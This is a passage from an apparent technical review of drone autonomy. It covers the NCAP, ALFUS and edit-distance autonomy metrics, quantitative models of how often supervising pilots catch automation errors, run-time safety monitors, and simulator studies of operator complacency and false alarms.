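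They then calculated a component score from ten features, including flight time, charging time, range, camera resolution, weight, number of sensors and number of preprogrammed behaviours. The features have different units, such as minutes, metres and grams, so they cannot be added directly. NCAP does not specify how to combine them, so the team compared several methods. Four methods rescale each feature and add the results. With all features weighted equally, drone B came second of seven under one rescaling and last under two others. Drone E came first under every method.

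Hertel and colleagues prefer a weighted product, which raises each feature φ to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

component score = φ₁^w₁ × φ₂^w₂ × … × φₙ^wₙ

Features for which less is better, such as charging time, get negative weights. Switching from metres to kilometres multiplies every drone's score by the same factor, so the ranking does not depend on the units, though it does depend on the weights. The table shows the product with equal weights and with weights the team chose, which give 45% of the total to sensors and preprogrammed behaviours.

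| Drone | Autonomy level | Component score, equal weights (rank) | Component score, chosen weights (rank) | Distance from drone E, chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.48 (6) | 3.17 (7) | 5.34 |
| B | 1 | 2.29 (7) | 4.66 (4) | 4.34 |
| C | 0 | 2.60 (5) | 4.51 (5) | 5.00 |
| D | 3 | 3.48 (4) | 5.36 (2) | 3.15 |
| E | 3 | 4.63 (1) | 8.51 (1) | 0 |
| F | 0 | 3.81 (2) | 5.01 (3) | 4.61 |
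| G | 0 | 3.56 (3) | 4.39 (6) | 5.10 |

To produce the last column, the team plotted each drone as a point, with its autonomy level on one axis and its component score on the other, and measured the distances between points. For drones A and E, the distance is √((3 − 3)² + (8.51 − 3.17)²) = 5.34. The original NCAP added the two scores, which the team criticised because one is a class and the other a measured quantity.

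Measuring each drone's distance from the best drone doesn't solve the problem. Drone A avoids obstacles and lands itself, but it is farther from the best drone than C, F and G, which have no autonomy. The component scores differ by up to 5.34 and the autonomy levels by at most 3, so a drone's hardware can outweigh its ability to fly without a person. The two separate scores are more informative than the distance.

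NCAP appeals to regulators mainly because they can have the score before anyone flies the aircraft. For the same reason, the score doesn't account for a human supervisor or the errors a supervisor misses. Hertel and colleagues describe NCAP as a measure of potential, not of actual performance. According to roboticlab.eu, a system that fails completely at its mission without help has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds.

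A related measure, the Mission Performance Potential, takes the mission into account by predicting the best performance a system could achieve on it at a given level of autonomy. The predicted performance can fall as autonomy rises. Because the measure covers only the best possible performance, it doesn't account for flights on which the pilot overlooks something.

### Judging autonomy from outside

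Someone who encounters an unknown drone cannot test its components or ask how often its pilot intervenes. Pittman proposes estimating its autonomy from its visible actions, by comparing them with what a human operator would do:

L ≡ ε( Σ Hₐ , Σ Oₐ ), with both sums running from time 0 to T

Hₐ stands for human actions from a lookup table and Oₐ for the observed actions. The sums collect the actions into two sequences, and ε is the edit distance between them, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If a human would climb, turn left, fly forward and land, and the drone climbs, turns left twice, flies forward and lands, the distance is 1, because removing one turn makes the sequences equal. A larger distance is supposed to indicate a more autonomous system.

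The algorithm has four steps:

1. Watch the system and look up each action in the table of human actions.
2. Keep the action if the table contains it.
3. When the observation ends, check whether the observed and human sets of actions are equivalent.
4. If they are, calculate the edit distance.

A score below 2 corresponds to level 1 on a five-level scale from the car industry, a score from 2 to 2.9 corresponds to level 2, and so on up to 5.9. Pittman treats the result as a minimum because a system may have abilities it did not use during the observation.

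The word "equivalent" in the third step causes a problem. If it means that the two sequences are identical, the distance is always 0 and every system is at level 1. If it means that they contain the same kinds of action in any order or number, the distance can be larger, but a drone that omits one of the human's actions gets no score. The paper also gives no rule for scaling the distance to the range from 0 to 5.9, although a long flight can contain many more differences than a short one.

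Pittman offers no test data for the measure. He argues that other measures require knowledge of a system's goals and design, which an outside observer lacks. He acknowledges that his measure works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent and depends on good sensor data, and that an adversary could cause it to give a wrong result.

Even if these problems were solved, errors would still be scored as autonomy. A drone that circles needlessly because of a faulty compass behaves less like a human pilot, so its score goes up. An observer also cannot tell whether the drone has a remote pilot or, if it does, whether the pilot has missed the fault or has noticed it and is waiting.

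Autonomy can also be scored by results. Antsaklis's *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, regardless of the means. Pittman's list gives the formula as a product of two terms, apparently one for the goals and one for the uncertainty. Such a score should fall when an uncorrected error ruins a mission, so it reflects missed errors better than an intervention count does. But it would not show whether the automation had made an unusually bad error or the pilot had missed an ordinary one. It would also leave out errors that did no harm.

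### Three measures applied to the same vehicles

Atyabi and colleagues compared three measures on an imaginary mission in which an underwater vehicle must travel from point a to point d via b and c, through a strong current and past obstacles. In one version, the vehicle does everything itself, including replanning when it falls behind schedule. In another, it plans its own path and avoids collisions, but an operator rearranges the tasks. In the last, a person controls it throughout.

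Besides Clough's levels, two other measures score autonomy on three axes each. MAP, by Mark Tilden of Los Alamos National Laboratory, scores mobility, the ability to acquire and use energy, and self-protection. The axes of the Draper Laboratory's measure include task planning and situation awareness, the latter estimated from the number of sensors and how the vehicle combines their data.

| Measure | Result for the three versions |
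|---|---|
| Draper | All three get the same scores |
| MAP | The versions differ, and the human-operated one shows the most capability |
| ACL | The clearest differences, with the fully autonomous version highest |

The Draper scores are identical because they depend on what a vehicle can do, regardless of who does it. With a constant, reliable link, a person on the surface can supply every ability that the autonomous version has on board. MAP ranks the human-operated version highest under the same assumption, but a vehicle on a deep dive would not have such a link.

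Even the ACL result depends on a generous reading of Clough's chart. The autonomous vehicle scored 9 for perception, 8 for decision-making and 6 for cooperation because it tracks other vehicles, replans continuously and avoids collisions. In the chart, those scores apply only to groups of vehicles. Under the single-vehicle entries it would score 4, 5 and 5, very close to the semi-autonomous version's scores. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020) present the same scenarios in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* and conclude that existing measures are either unreliable or unsuitable for some types of vehicle.

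The authors assigned the scores in this thought experiment themselves, so it can reveal ambiguities in the measures but not how often real evaluators would disagree. Two of its findings apply directly to aircraft. A lone drone raises the same question about the multi-vehicle levels of ACL, which was designed for aircraft. A measure like Draper's would also fail to distinguish a drone that flies itself from one flown skilfully by a person, because both can show the same abilities.

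The objection to MAP applies less well to drones. Water blocks most radio communication, so an operator may be unable to help an underwater vehicle for most of a dive, whereas a drone pilot usually has a working link. This difference also limits what the comparison can show about supervision. On most drone flights the pilot is in contact and could catch an error, but none of the three versions includes an operator who overlooks one.

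### An inspection drone with a failed sensor

In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs the cables of a railway bridge. It maps the cables with an obstacle sensor, plans a path between them and follows that path, while a remote pilot watches and can take over.

Under NCAP, the drone's autonomy level is 3 because it has all four layers. To keep the component score simple, suppose the evaluator uses only three equally weighted features: 25 minutes of flight time, 8 sensors and 5 preprogrammed behaviours. The component score is the cube root of 25 × 8 × 5, which is 10.

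The other measure is the ALFUS share of intervention time, which counts only the time the pilot controls the drone. On a normal 20-minute inspection, the pilot holds the drone still for 2 minutes while trains pass, so the share is 2 / 20 = 10%.

Then the obstacle sensor fails silently. The obstacle map on the pilot's screen freezes, but the camera still works. During the next inspection the drone heads for a cable four times. Each time, a pilot who notices takes over for one minute. If the pilot doesn't notice, the drone happens to pass just beside the cable.

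| Flight | NCAP level | NCAP component score | ALFUS intervention share | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor works | 3 | 10 | 2 / 20 = 10% | No errors |
| Sensor fails, pilot catches all four errors | 3 | 10 | 6 / 20 = 30% | 4 of 4 |
| Sensor fails, pilot catches one | 3 | 10 | 3 / 20 = 15% | 1 of 4 |
| Sensor fails, pilot catches none | 3 | 10 | 2 / 20 = 10% | 0 of 4 |

The NCAP scores don't change because the evaluator calculated them before the flight. If someone discovered the fault and removed the sensor from the count, the component score would drop only to the cube root of 25 × 7 × 5 = 875, or about 9.56. The formula treats the obstacle sensor like any other, although the drone cannot fly safely between the cables without it. A new evaluation might also lower the autonomy level, since the drone no longer maps its surroundings. (Costello and Xu have proposed a measure that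 deals with sensor degradation.)

The intervention share changes only to the extent that the pilot notices the fault. The drone looks least independent with the most attentive pilot, because that pilot intervenes most. If the pilot notices nothing, the share is the same as on the flight with a working sensor, so an operator who reviewed only this figure would have no reason to inspect the drone.

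The rest of ALFUS helps only a little. The bridge and the mission have not changed, so most of their complexity scores stay the same. The number of features the drone recognises would fall, but an evaluator would discover this only by testing the drone against cables in known positions.

We know about the errors in the last column only because the example specifies four. On a real flight, the pilot's log would list the corrections but not the errors the pilot missed. To calculate a detection rate, somebody has to know about the errors independently of the pilot, either by creating them in a simulator or by reconstructing them from recorded flight data.

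## How the chance of catching an error changes what a level means

Neither JARUS level 3 nor the FAA's supervised category specifies what share of errors the supervising pilot must catch. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to show how much the meaning of a level depends on that share.

### From automation errors to residual errors

Let e be the number of automation errors per flight hour, d the detection rate, and c the chance that the pilot recovers correctly after noticing an error in time. The pilot then deals with a share dc of the errors. The rest make up the residual error rate r, the errors per flight hour that nobody catches and corrects in time:

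r = e(1 − dc)

Suppose the target is a residual error rate of at most 0.00001 errors per flight hour, or one in 100,000 hours. If the pilot always recovers correctly after detecting an error (c = 1), the automation may make up to 0.00001 / (1 − d) errors per hour.

| Detection rate d | Automation errors the target permits per hour | Equivalent to one error in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody watching) | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
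| 0.6 | 0.000025 | 40,000 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

Two drones could both be at level 3, one with a pilot who catches 99% of errors and the other with a pilot who catches 60%. For the same number of errors to go uncaught, the second drone needs automation that is 40 times as reliable as the first's. Its automation can make only 2.5 times as many errors as an unsupervised drone's, so its safety requirements are closer to those of an unsupervised drone than to those of the other level 3 drone.

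Small differences in detection rate matter most among pilots who catch nearly every error. If the detection rate drops from 0.99 to 0.98, the permitted error rate halves, but a drop from 0.60 to 0.59 reduces it by only about 2%.

In a review of research on failure detection, MITRE, an American research organisation, cites Curry and Gai (1976), who divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. In the formula, c covers identification and correction. If a pilot notices 99% of errors but mishandles one in ten of those, dc is 0.891, and the permitted error rate falls from 0.001 to about 0.000092 per hour, which removes nearly all the benefit of the high detection rate.

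An average detection rate can also be misleading, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a drone has 0.001 announced failures per hour, of which the pilot catches 99%, and 0.0001 misleading outputs per hour, of which the pilot catches 20%. The average detection rate is about 92%. But the announced failures leave 0.00001 residual errors per hour, while the misleading outputs leave 0.00008, eight times as many, although they occur a tenth as often. It is therefore better to calculate r for each kind of error and add the results.

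### How much time is left to notice

The detection rate depends on the time available as well as on the pilot's ability. Suppose an automation error makes a drone descend at 5 metres per second from 100 metres. It will reach the ground in 20 seconds. If the link delay is 1 second and the pilot needs 4 seconds to respond, the pilot has 15 seconds to notice the error.

Fifteen seconds is plenty for a pilot who is looking at the right display. But a pilot who checks 12 aircraft in turn, for 5 seconds each, returns to each one only every 60 seconds. If the error starts at a random moment and there is no alert, the chance that the next check begins within 15 seconds is 15/60 = 0.25. An error that starts during a check might be visible immediately, which would raise the chance to 20/60, or about a third. With d = 0.25, the target permits about 0.000013 automation errors per hour, barely more than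 with no pilot.

With six aircraft the chance is 0.5, and with three the pilot always returns in time, even though each aircraft has the same level in every case. A faster link would hardly help the pilot of 12 aircraft, since removing the delay raises the chance only to 16/60, or about 0.27. Flying at 200 metres instead of 100 raises it to 35/60, or about 0.58. A reliable alert would help most, because the pilot would learn of the error without waiting for the next check.

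The calculation assumes that the error is visible as soon as it starts. But Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that an automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. For example, an autopilot might add power as ice builds up on a drone, keeping its height normal until the motors reach their limit. If compensation hid the error for the first 10 of the 15 seconds in the earlier example, the pilot of 12 aircraft would have a chance of only 5/60, or about 0.08, of catching the error.

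Four seconds may also be too short for a response. Bainbridge, a psychologist, described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without this preparation, someone who has to act quickly must decide on minimal information. She thought manual shutdown was suitable if operators could leave the process for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response. Her example was a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", but a drone at 100 metres has much less height to lose than an airliner.

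### Errors that also corrupt the pilot's display

A better pilot cannot always reduce the residual error rate if the same fault misleads both the automation and the pilot. The formula so far does not account for such faults. For example, if a drone's only altimeter reads too high, the autopilot descends too far while the pilot's display shows a normal height. Faulty sensors have misled automation and crew together in real accidents.

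Let b be the share of automation errors that also corrupt what the pilot sees, and assume that the pilot catches none of these. The pilot catches a share d of the others. With c = 1, the residual error rate is:

r = e[b + (1 − b)(1 − d)]

The table shows how many automation errors per hour the target of 0.00001 now permits.

| Share with a shared cause, b | d = 0.6 | d = 0.99 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
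| 0 | 0.000025 | 0.001 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 0.0000246 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000217 | 0.000092 | 0.0001 |

The last column describes a perfect pilot, who catches every visible error. The residual error rate r is then eb, and training and attention cannot reduce it further. If one error in ten has a shared cause, r is a tenth of e.

Shared causes reduce the permitted error rate by more than nine tenths for a pilot who catches 99% of the visible errors, but matter little for one who misses 40% of them. An operator with good pilots would therefore gain more from giving them an independent source of information, such as a second altimeter of a different type, than from further training. The second source helps only if the pilot compares it with the first, or if software does so and reports a disagreement.

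### False alarms and needless interventions

A pilot can also make a flight less safe by overruling automation that was right. This risk is considerable when errors are rare, because nearly all of the automation's outputs are then correct.

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and a pilot or warning system detects 90% of wrong outputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Bayes's rule gives the chance that an output is wrong, given that it has set off an alarm:

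P(wrong | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 90 of these cause an alarm. But 4,995 of the 99,900 correct outputs also cause alarms, so only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, fewer than 2%, are true. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba found the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that most alarms are false even when the warning system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

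Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the pilot does next. If the pilot makes the drone hover and checks the camera, they may cost only a little time. If the pilot cancels a correct detour around a radio mast, one false alarm could cause a collision. To include this in the model, let n be the number of correct outputs per hour, f the false alarm rate and q the chance that a needless intervention does as much harm as a residual error:

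harmful events per hour = e(1 − dc) + nfq

With one output per hour, e is 0.001 and n is 0.999. Without a pilot, there are 0.001 harmful events per hour. A pilot with the rates above and perfect recovery reduces this to 0.00015 if one needless intervention in 1,000 does harm. If one in 50 does harm, the total is about 0.0011, slightly higher than without a pilot. The totals with and without a pilot are equal when about 1.8% of needless interventions do harm, because the pilot makes 4,995 needless interventions for every 90 errors caught (90 / 4,995 ≈ 0.018).

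If frequent false alarms make the pilot stop trusting the alarm, d falls too. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an automated aid may outperform a person alone only if the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low.

### Why better automation may have worse supervisors

Bainbridge argues that automation makes both parts of the operator's job harder. If so, improving e through automation may also change d and c, which the formula appears to treat as independent of e.

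She first treats monitoring as a problem of attention. Citing studies of vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do this job, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

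Engineers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more factors into account. Even an alert operator then cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this check an "impossible task" if human judgement was too poor to make the decision itself.

Taking over depends on skills that fade without practice. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the strange response comes from the fault or from the correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

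Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of a changing situation, calls a related problem the automation conundrum. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes her as saying that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. By "more automation" she means automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) gives her reasons: people become complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much and get bored, and all of these get worse as the automation improves.

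Endsley applied the claim to unmanned aircraft at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018). She presented US Air Force data in which unmanned aircraft had six times the mishap rate of manned ones. That figure is weak evidence for the conundrum, since the two kinds of aircraft differ in many ways besides their automation.

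If the conundrum is true, the model shows when it would cancel out an improvement in the automation. With e = 0.001, d = 0.9 and c = 1, the residual error rate is 0.0001. If engineers reduce e to 0.0002 but the pilot relaxes and d falls to 0.5, the residual error rate is still 0.0001. If d falls to 0.3, the rate rises to 0.00014, and the better automation has made the flight less safe.

This effect has a limit, though. A pilot who catches 90% of errors reduces the residual error rate to a tenth of e, so losing that pilot's attention completely can multiply that rate by ten at most. If the automation becomes more than ten times as reliable, the flight is safer even with a pilot who notices nothing. For a pilot who catches 99%, the automation has to become more than a hundred times as reliable. Endsley's claim can therefore be true even if better automation makes flights safer overall, and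 the danger is greatest when automation improves only moderately.

The evidence for Endsley's claim is mixed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With higher degrees of automation, people performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved professional operators in complex settings. The studies also varied how much the automation did, so they support the part of the claim about more automation better than the part about more reliable automation.

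In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. The operators' measured awareness even improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study had only eight crews and that a relief valve failed while the automation that helped the crews follow procedures kept working. Spotting a stuck valve with the help of working automation is a different task from noticing that the automation is wrong, so the second objection is important here, although it only weakens the counterevidence.

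### Using a machine as the monitor

If people are poor at watching reliable automation, a machine could do it instead. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of using each. The comparison takes into account each candidate's chances of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be, and how likely a failure is.

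In a simplified example that counts only harm, 1,000 out of a million outputs are wrong. The pilot misses 10% of the errors and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct outputs, while a machine misses 20% and raises false alarms on 1%. If a needless intervention does 1% as much harm as a missed error, the pilot's total harm equals that of about 600 missed errors (100 + 499.5), and the machine's equals that of about 300 (200 + 99.9). The machine is then the better choice, although it misses twice as many errors. If a needless intervention does only 0.01% as much harm as a missed error, the totals are about 105 and 201, and the pilot is better.

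A run-time monitor is a machine check, independent of the automation, that can switch the aircraft to a simpler safe behaviour in flight. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain an industry standard for such monitors on unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally flies under a complex function, such as an autopilot based on machine learning, that engineers cannot show to be safe by the usual methods. A safety monitor continuously checks that function, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both. If either passes a set threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic ground collision avoidance system, in which the recovery is a predefined roll and pull-up.

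A monitor on board the drone that descends by mistake could measure its height above the ground ten times a second and start a climb at 40 metres. If the drone is descending at 5 metres per second, this leaves 8 seconds for the climb to take effect. The monitor does not depend on the link to respond and has no other aircraft to check.

A monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks. To stop the descent, it only has to detect that the drone is too low, not work out why the autopilot is descending. Ancel (2022) requires a monitor to be independent of the autopilot, less complex and less likely to fail. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar principle in the Boeing 777, which runs a second flight controller alongside its complex one. The second controller is based on the simpler control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

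The recovery function has to be safe too, and engineers traditionally prove this in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, groups of simulated F-16s with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

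A monitor protects only against errors that it can detect and that a recovery function can handle. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore require both detection and recovery for every condition in which the complex function operates. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or rule out flight in those conditions. For example, a monitor that keeps an inspection drone inside a permitted area does not prevent the drone from hitting a cable there. According to the National Academies, Kaliardos pointed out at the workshop where Endsley spoke that automation has only a limited understanding of the wider situation. This makes it hard for automation to warn of its own failures when the cause lies in its surroundings.

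A monitor, like a pilot, can miss an error if it relies on the same faulty data as the autopilot. If an altimeter shows a safe height when the aircraft is too low, a monitor that uses the same altimeter will also measure a safe height. The standard therefore requires checks on unverified data before the monitor uses them, but a consistency check needs something independent to compare the data with.

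The threshold is also a compromise. Starting the climb at 60 metres leaves more time but interrupts more flights that were never in danger. Starting at 10 metres leaves only 2 seconds, which may not be enough.

A safe recovery is also harder to find for an aircraft than for a factory machine, which can often just stop. In a German Aerospace Center project on cargo drones, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. Ending the flight is acceptable for a drone over empty land, but not for every aircraft or place.

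If a monitor stops 99% of errors and a pilot catches 60% of the rest, the residual error rate is e × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004e, and the target permits 0.0025 automation errors per hour, compared with 0.001 with the monitor alone. But the errors that get past the monitor may also be unusually hard for the pilot to notice. If the pilot catches only 10% of them, the permitted rate is about 0.0011, so the pilot adds very little.

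Some designs still rely on the pilot for recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot backed up first by an automatic recovery function and then by a pilot on board. They also describe an experimental aircraft on which a human safety pilot takes over when the flight controller behaves incorrectly. A similar unmanned aircraft could reach JARUS level 4 for the errors that its monitor detects and announces. The pilot would still have to monitor continuously, as at level 3, for any other errors that a person is supposed to catch.

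## Simulator experiments on how often operators catch errors

Researchers can count missed errors in a simulator because they decide in advance which alarms will be false or which targets the software will mislabel, and record what the operator does each time. In one experiment with a single simulated drone, groups of student pilots caught between 42% and 100% of system failures, depending on how busy they were and how their warning system behaved.

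Fewer experiments count the errors operators catch than the amount of research suggests. Many instead measure how much operators trust the automation or how hard they feel they are working. Neither measure shows whether operators catch errors, because they can trust a system and still notice when it fails, or distrust it and be too busy to check.

### False alarms and missing alarms

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested how an unreliable warning system affects a pilot's attention. Each of 39 student pilots flew one simulated drone through nine mission legs. The pilots had to fly to a target and describe it, look for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watch gauges for system failures. There were ten failures, and the pilot had 30 seconds to report each one before the screen flashed red.

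One group of pilots had no warning system, and another had one that was always right. The other two groups had systems that were 60% reliable, meaning each made four mistakes for ten failures. One of these systems gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect but not how often it would happen.

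| Warning system | Failures caught, low workload | Failures caught, high workload | Average response time, high workload | Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, low workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 11.5 s | 13.0% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 4.8 s | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 100% | 42% | 23.3 s | 11.3% |
| Mostly missed failures | 100% | 58% | 14.8 s | 18.6% |

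At low workload, every group caught every failure, and pilots with any of the warning systems responded faster than those without one. At high workload, when a failure occurred during a target inspection, pilots with either unreliable system did worse than those without a system. Pilots without a warning system missed 8% of these failures, while those whose system gave frequent false alarms missed 58%. That system missed only one failure in the whole session, so its users must have ignored some true alarms or responded too late. An average response of 23 seconds would also be too slow for a drone descending at 5 metres per second from 100 metres, which would reach the ground in 20 seconds.

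Wickens and his co-authors explain these results with two concepts from Meyer. Compliance is how readily a person responds when an alarm sounds, and reliance is how much the person assumes all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduced compliance. At high workload, pilots who had false alarms took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect system. They then took about 7 more seconds to respond, apparently checking whether the alarm was true.

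Pilots whose warning system missed failures relied on it less. They looked at the gauges more than pilots with no warning system, yet caught fewer failures at high workload. At low workload, they found 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for pilots without a warning system, although the evidence for an effect on this task is weak (p = 0.10).

False alarms could be a much bigger problem outside the simulator. About three in four alarms in the false-alarm group were true. When failures are rare, nearly all alarms can be false, so working pilots may have much more reason to ignore them.

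These percentages measure how often pilots caught aircraft failures, which is slightly different from how often they caught the warning system's errors. The 58% combines failures that the system announced with failures that it missed. A separate rate for the missed ones would show how well pilots compensate for a silent warning system, but Wickens and colleagues do not give one. They also do not give how often pilots reported a failure when nothing was wrong, so readers cannot calculate d′. With only about ten pilots in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The eye-tracking times for unaided pilots are also hard to reconcile with their response times, since these pilots first looked at the gauges after 19 seconds on average but responded after 11.5.

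### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon synthesized earlier studies of aids that diagnose problems. They estimated that when such an aid is less than about 70% reliable, a person may do as well or better without it.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) later used the figure for a slightly different purpose, as the reliability that automation needs for operators to keep using it. But people may keep using an aid that worsens their performance, or abandon one that would have helped them.

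The student pilots' results also suggest that the threshold is not fixed. At low workload, warning systems with 60% reliability sped up responses without causing any missed failures. At high workload, the two systems with the same reliability had different effects, because false alarms did more damage than missed failures. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the workload and the proportion of each kind of mistake.

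The threshold is even less informative about supervised automation in normal flight. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99.9% of the time is far above 70%, even if its pilot never notices its errors. The threshold is based on comparing people with and without an aid, but a safety case for supervised automation must also show how often the pilot catches the automation's errors.

### Four drones at four levels of automation

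Rebensky's team tested whether the level of automation affects how many errors people correct. Each of the 41 participants supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each soldier had to be labeled friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end the participant chose a route free of enemies. Every participant flew one five-minute mission in each of four conditions.

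| Condition | Who labels the target | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's list |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant | 1 |
| Advice | The participant, after seeing the drone's suggestion | 4 |
| Consent | The drone preselects a label, which the participant confirms or changes | 5 |
| Veto | The drone labels the target and files it as solved; the participant can change the label afterwards | 7 |

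"Veto" is a slightly misleading name for the last condition because the participant, unlike an operator at level 6, could only reverse a decision the drone had already made.

On each mission, the drones flew past two targets without photographing them. In the three conditions with automatic labels, they also mislabelled two targets. Detection and labelling were therefore each about 92% reliable, and the researchers told participants to expect about 90%. Participants could correct a wrong label or photograph a missed target themselves.

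| Condition | Targets correct | Workload score | Wrong convoy routes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto were about equally good for overall accuracy and workload, and both were better than manual control or advice. But participants corrected fewer wrong labels as the level of autonomy increased, and fewest under veto. They also found fewer missed targets under veto than in any other condition, including manual control. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, so the evidence for them is only suggestive.

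The veto result shows how a good overall score can hide poor error detection. The drones labelled 22 of the 26 targets correctly, so if the percentage refers to all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored about 85%. The average was 88.5%, or about 23 targets, so participants made a net correction of only about one of the four errors.

Participants seem to have been poor judges of how well they caught errors. Most said that the veto condition helped them scan and monitor the drones and gave them more time to catch wrong labels, but they caught the fewest in that condition. If an operator asks pilots whether they have enough time to monitor the automation, the pilots may therefore wrongly say yes.

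The study attributes the result to complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking the automation too little, while automation bias means following its advice without comparing it enough with other information. In this task, a complacent participant might never open the photograph, while a biased one might open it and accept the wrong label anyway. A design that reminds operators to check might help the first participant but not the second. The simulator marked each event a participant had opened, which could have separated the two explanations, but the published results combine them.

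Consent performed best overall, with the highest target accuracy, lower workload than manual control or advice, and better correction of errors than veto. The team compares this with a 2002 experiment by Ruff and others, who tested a drone aid that was 95% accurate and also found the greatest gains when the automation asked for consent, compared with manual control or full automation. Their explanation was that manual control gives an overloaded operator no relief, while too much automation leaves the operator unaware of what is happening until it is too late.

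These findings partly resemble the disputed lumberjack effect from the 2014 synthesis by Onnasch and others, in which automation improves routine performance but worsens the handling of failures. The veto condition fits this pattern. The consent condition fits less well, because it improved routine performance over manual control and participants also found more of the missed targets. Automation may therefore help people catch some errors if it leaves them time to look around but still requires them to confirm each decision.

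The difference between the advice and consent conditions may be due partly to the wording of the messages, not just the level of autonomy. Under advice, the drone reported that it "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while under consent it reported that it had "marked" the soldier as one. The word "thinks" may have made people more doubtful.

### Errors after a run of correct routes

Experience of reliable automation can also change how carefully people check it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which participants assigned tasks to simulated drones and chose new routes for them. The share of each job done by the software could vary.

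The first experiment compared three levels of automation, with participants supervising either one vehicle or three. Participants took longer to choose routes at the highest level because they spent time checking the automation's imperfect advice.

In a later experiment, with more frequent and more difficult tasks, participants became complacent at the higher level of autonomy. For example, they missed a routing error after a series of correct routes. When the routing software was unreliable, they did better at the lower level, where they made more of the selections themselves. The two experiments are compatible if people check carefully at first and relax once the automation has been right many times. The summary does not include the share of errors participants missed, so the size of the effect is unclear.

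Giving a drone's tasks different levels of autonomy may cause a further problem. Participants assigned tasks and chose routes faster when both had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers think mixed levels made it harder to remember what the automation was currently doing. Even if every task has the right category, a pilot may find it confusing to supervise one task closely and another hardly at all.

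The Air Force team also tried changing the level during the mission. The software took over more of an image analysis task when a participant's performance worsened and gave work back when it improved. This made participants faster and more accurate at the task than when the level stayed the same. However, the first version tended to keep them at high levels, where complacency is more likely, because good results with the automation's help rarely triggered a return to lower levels. The team therefore made it easier to move down than up.

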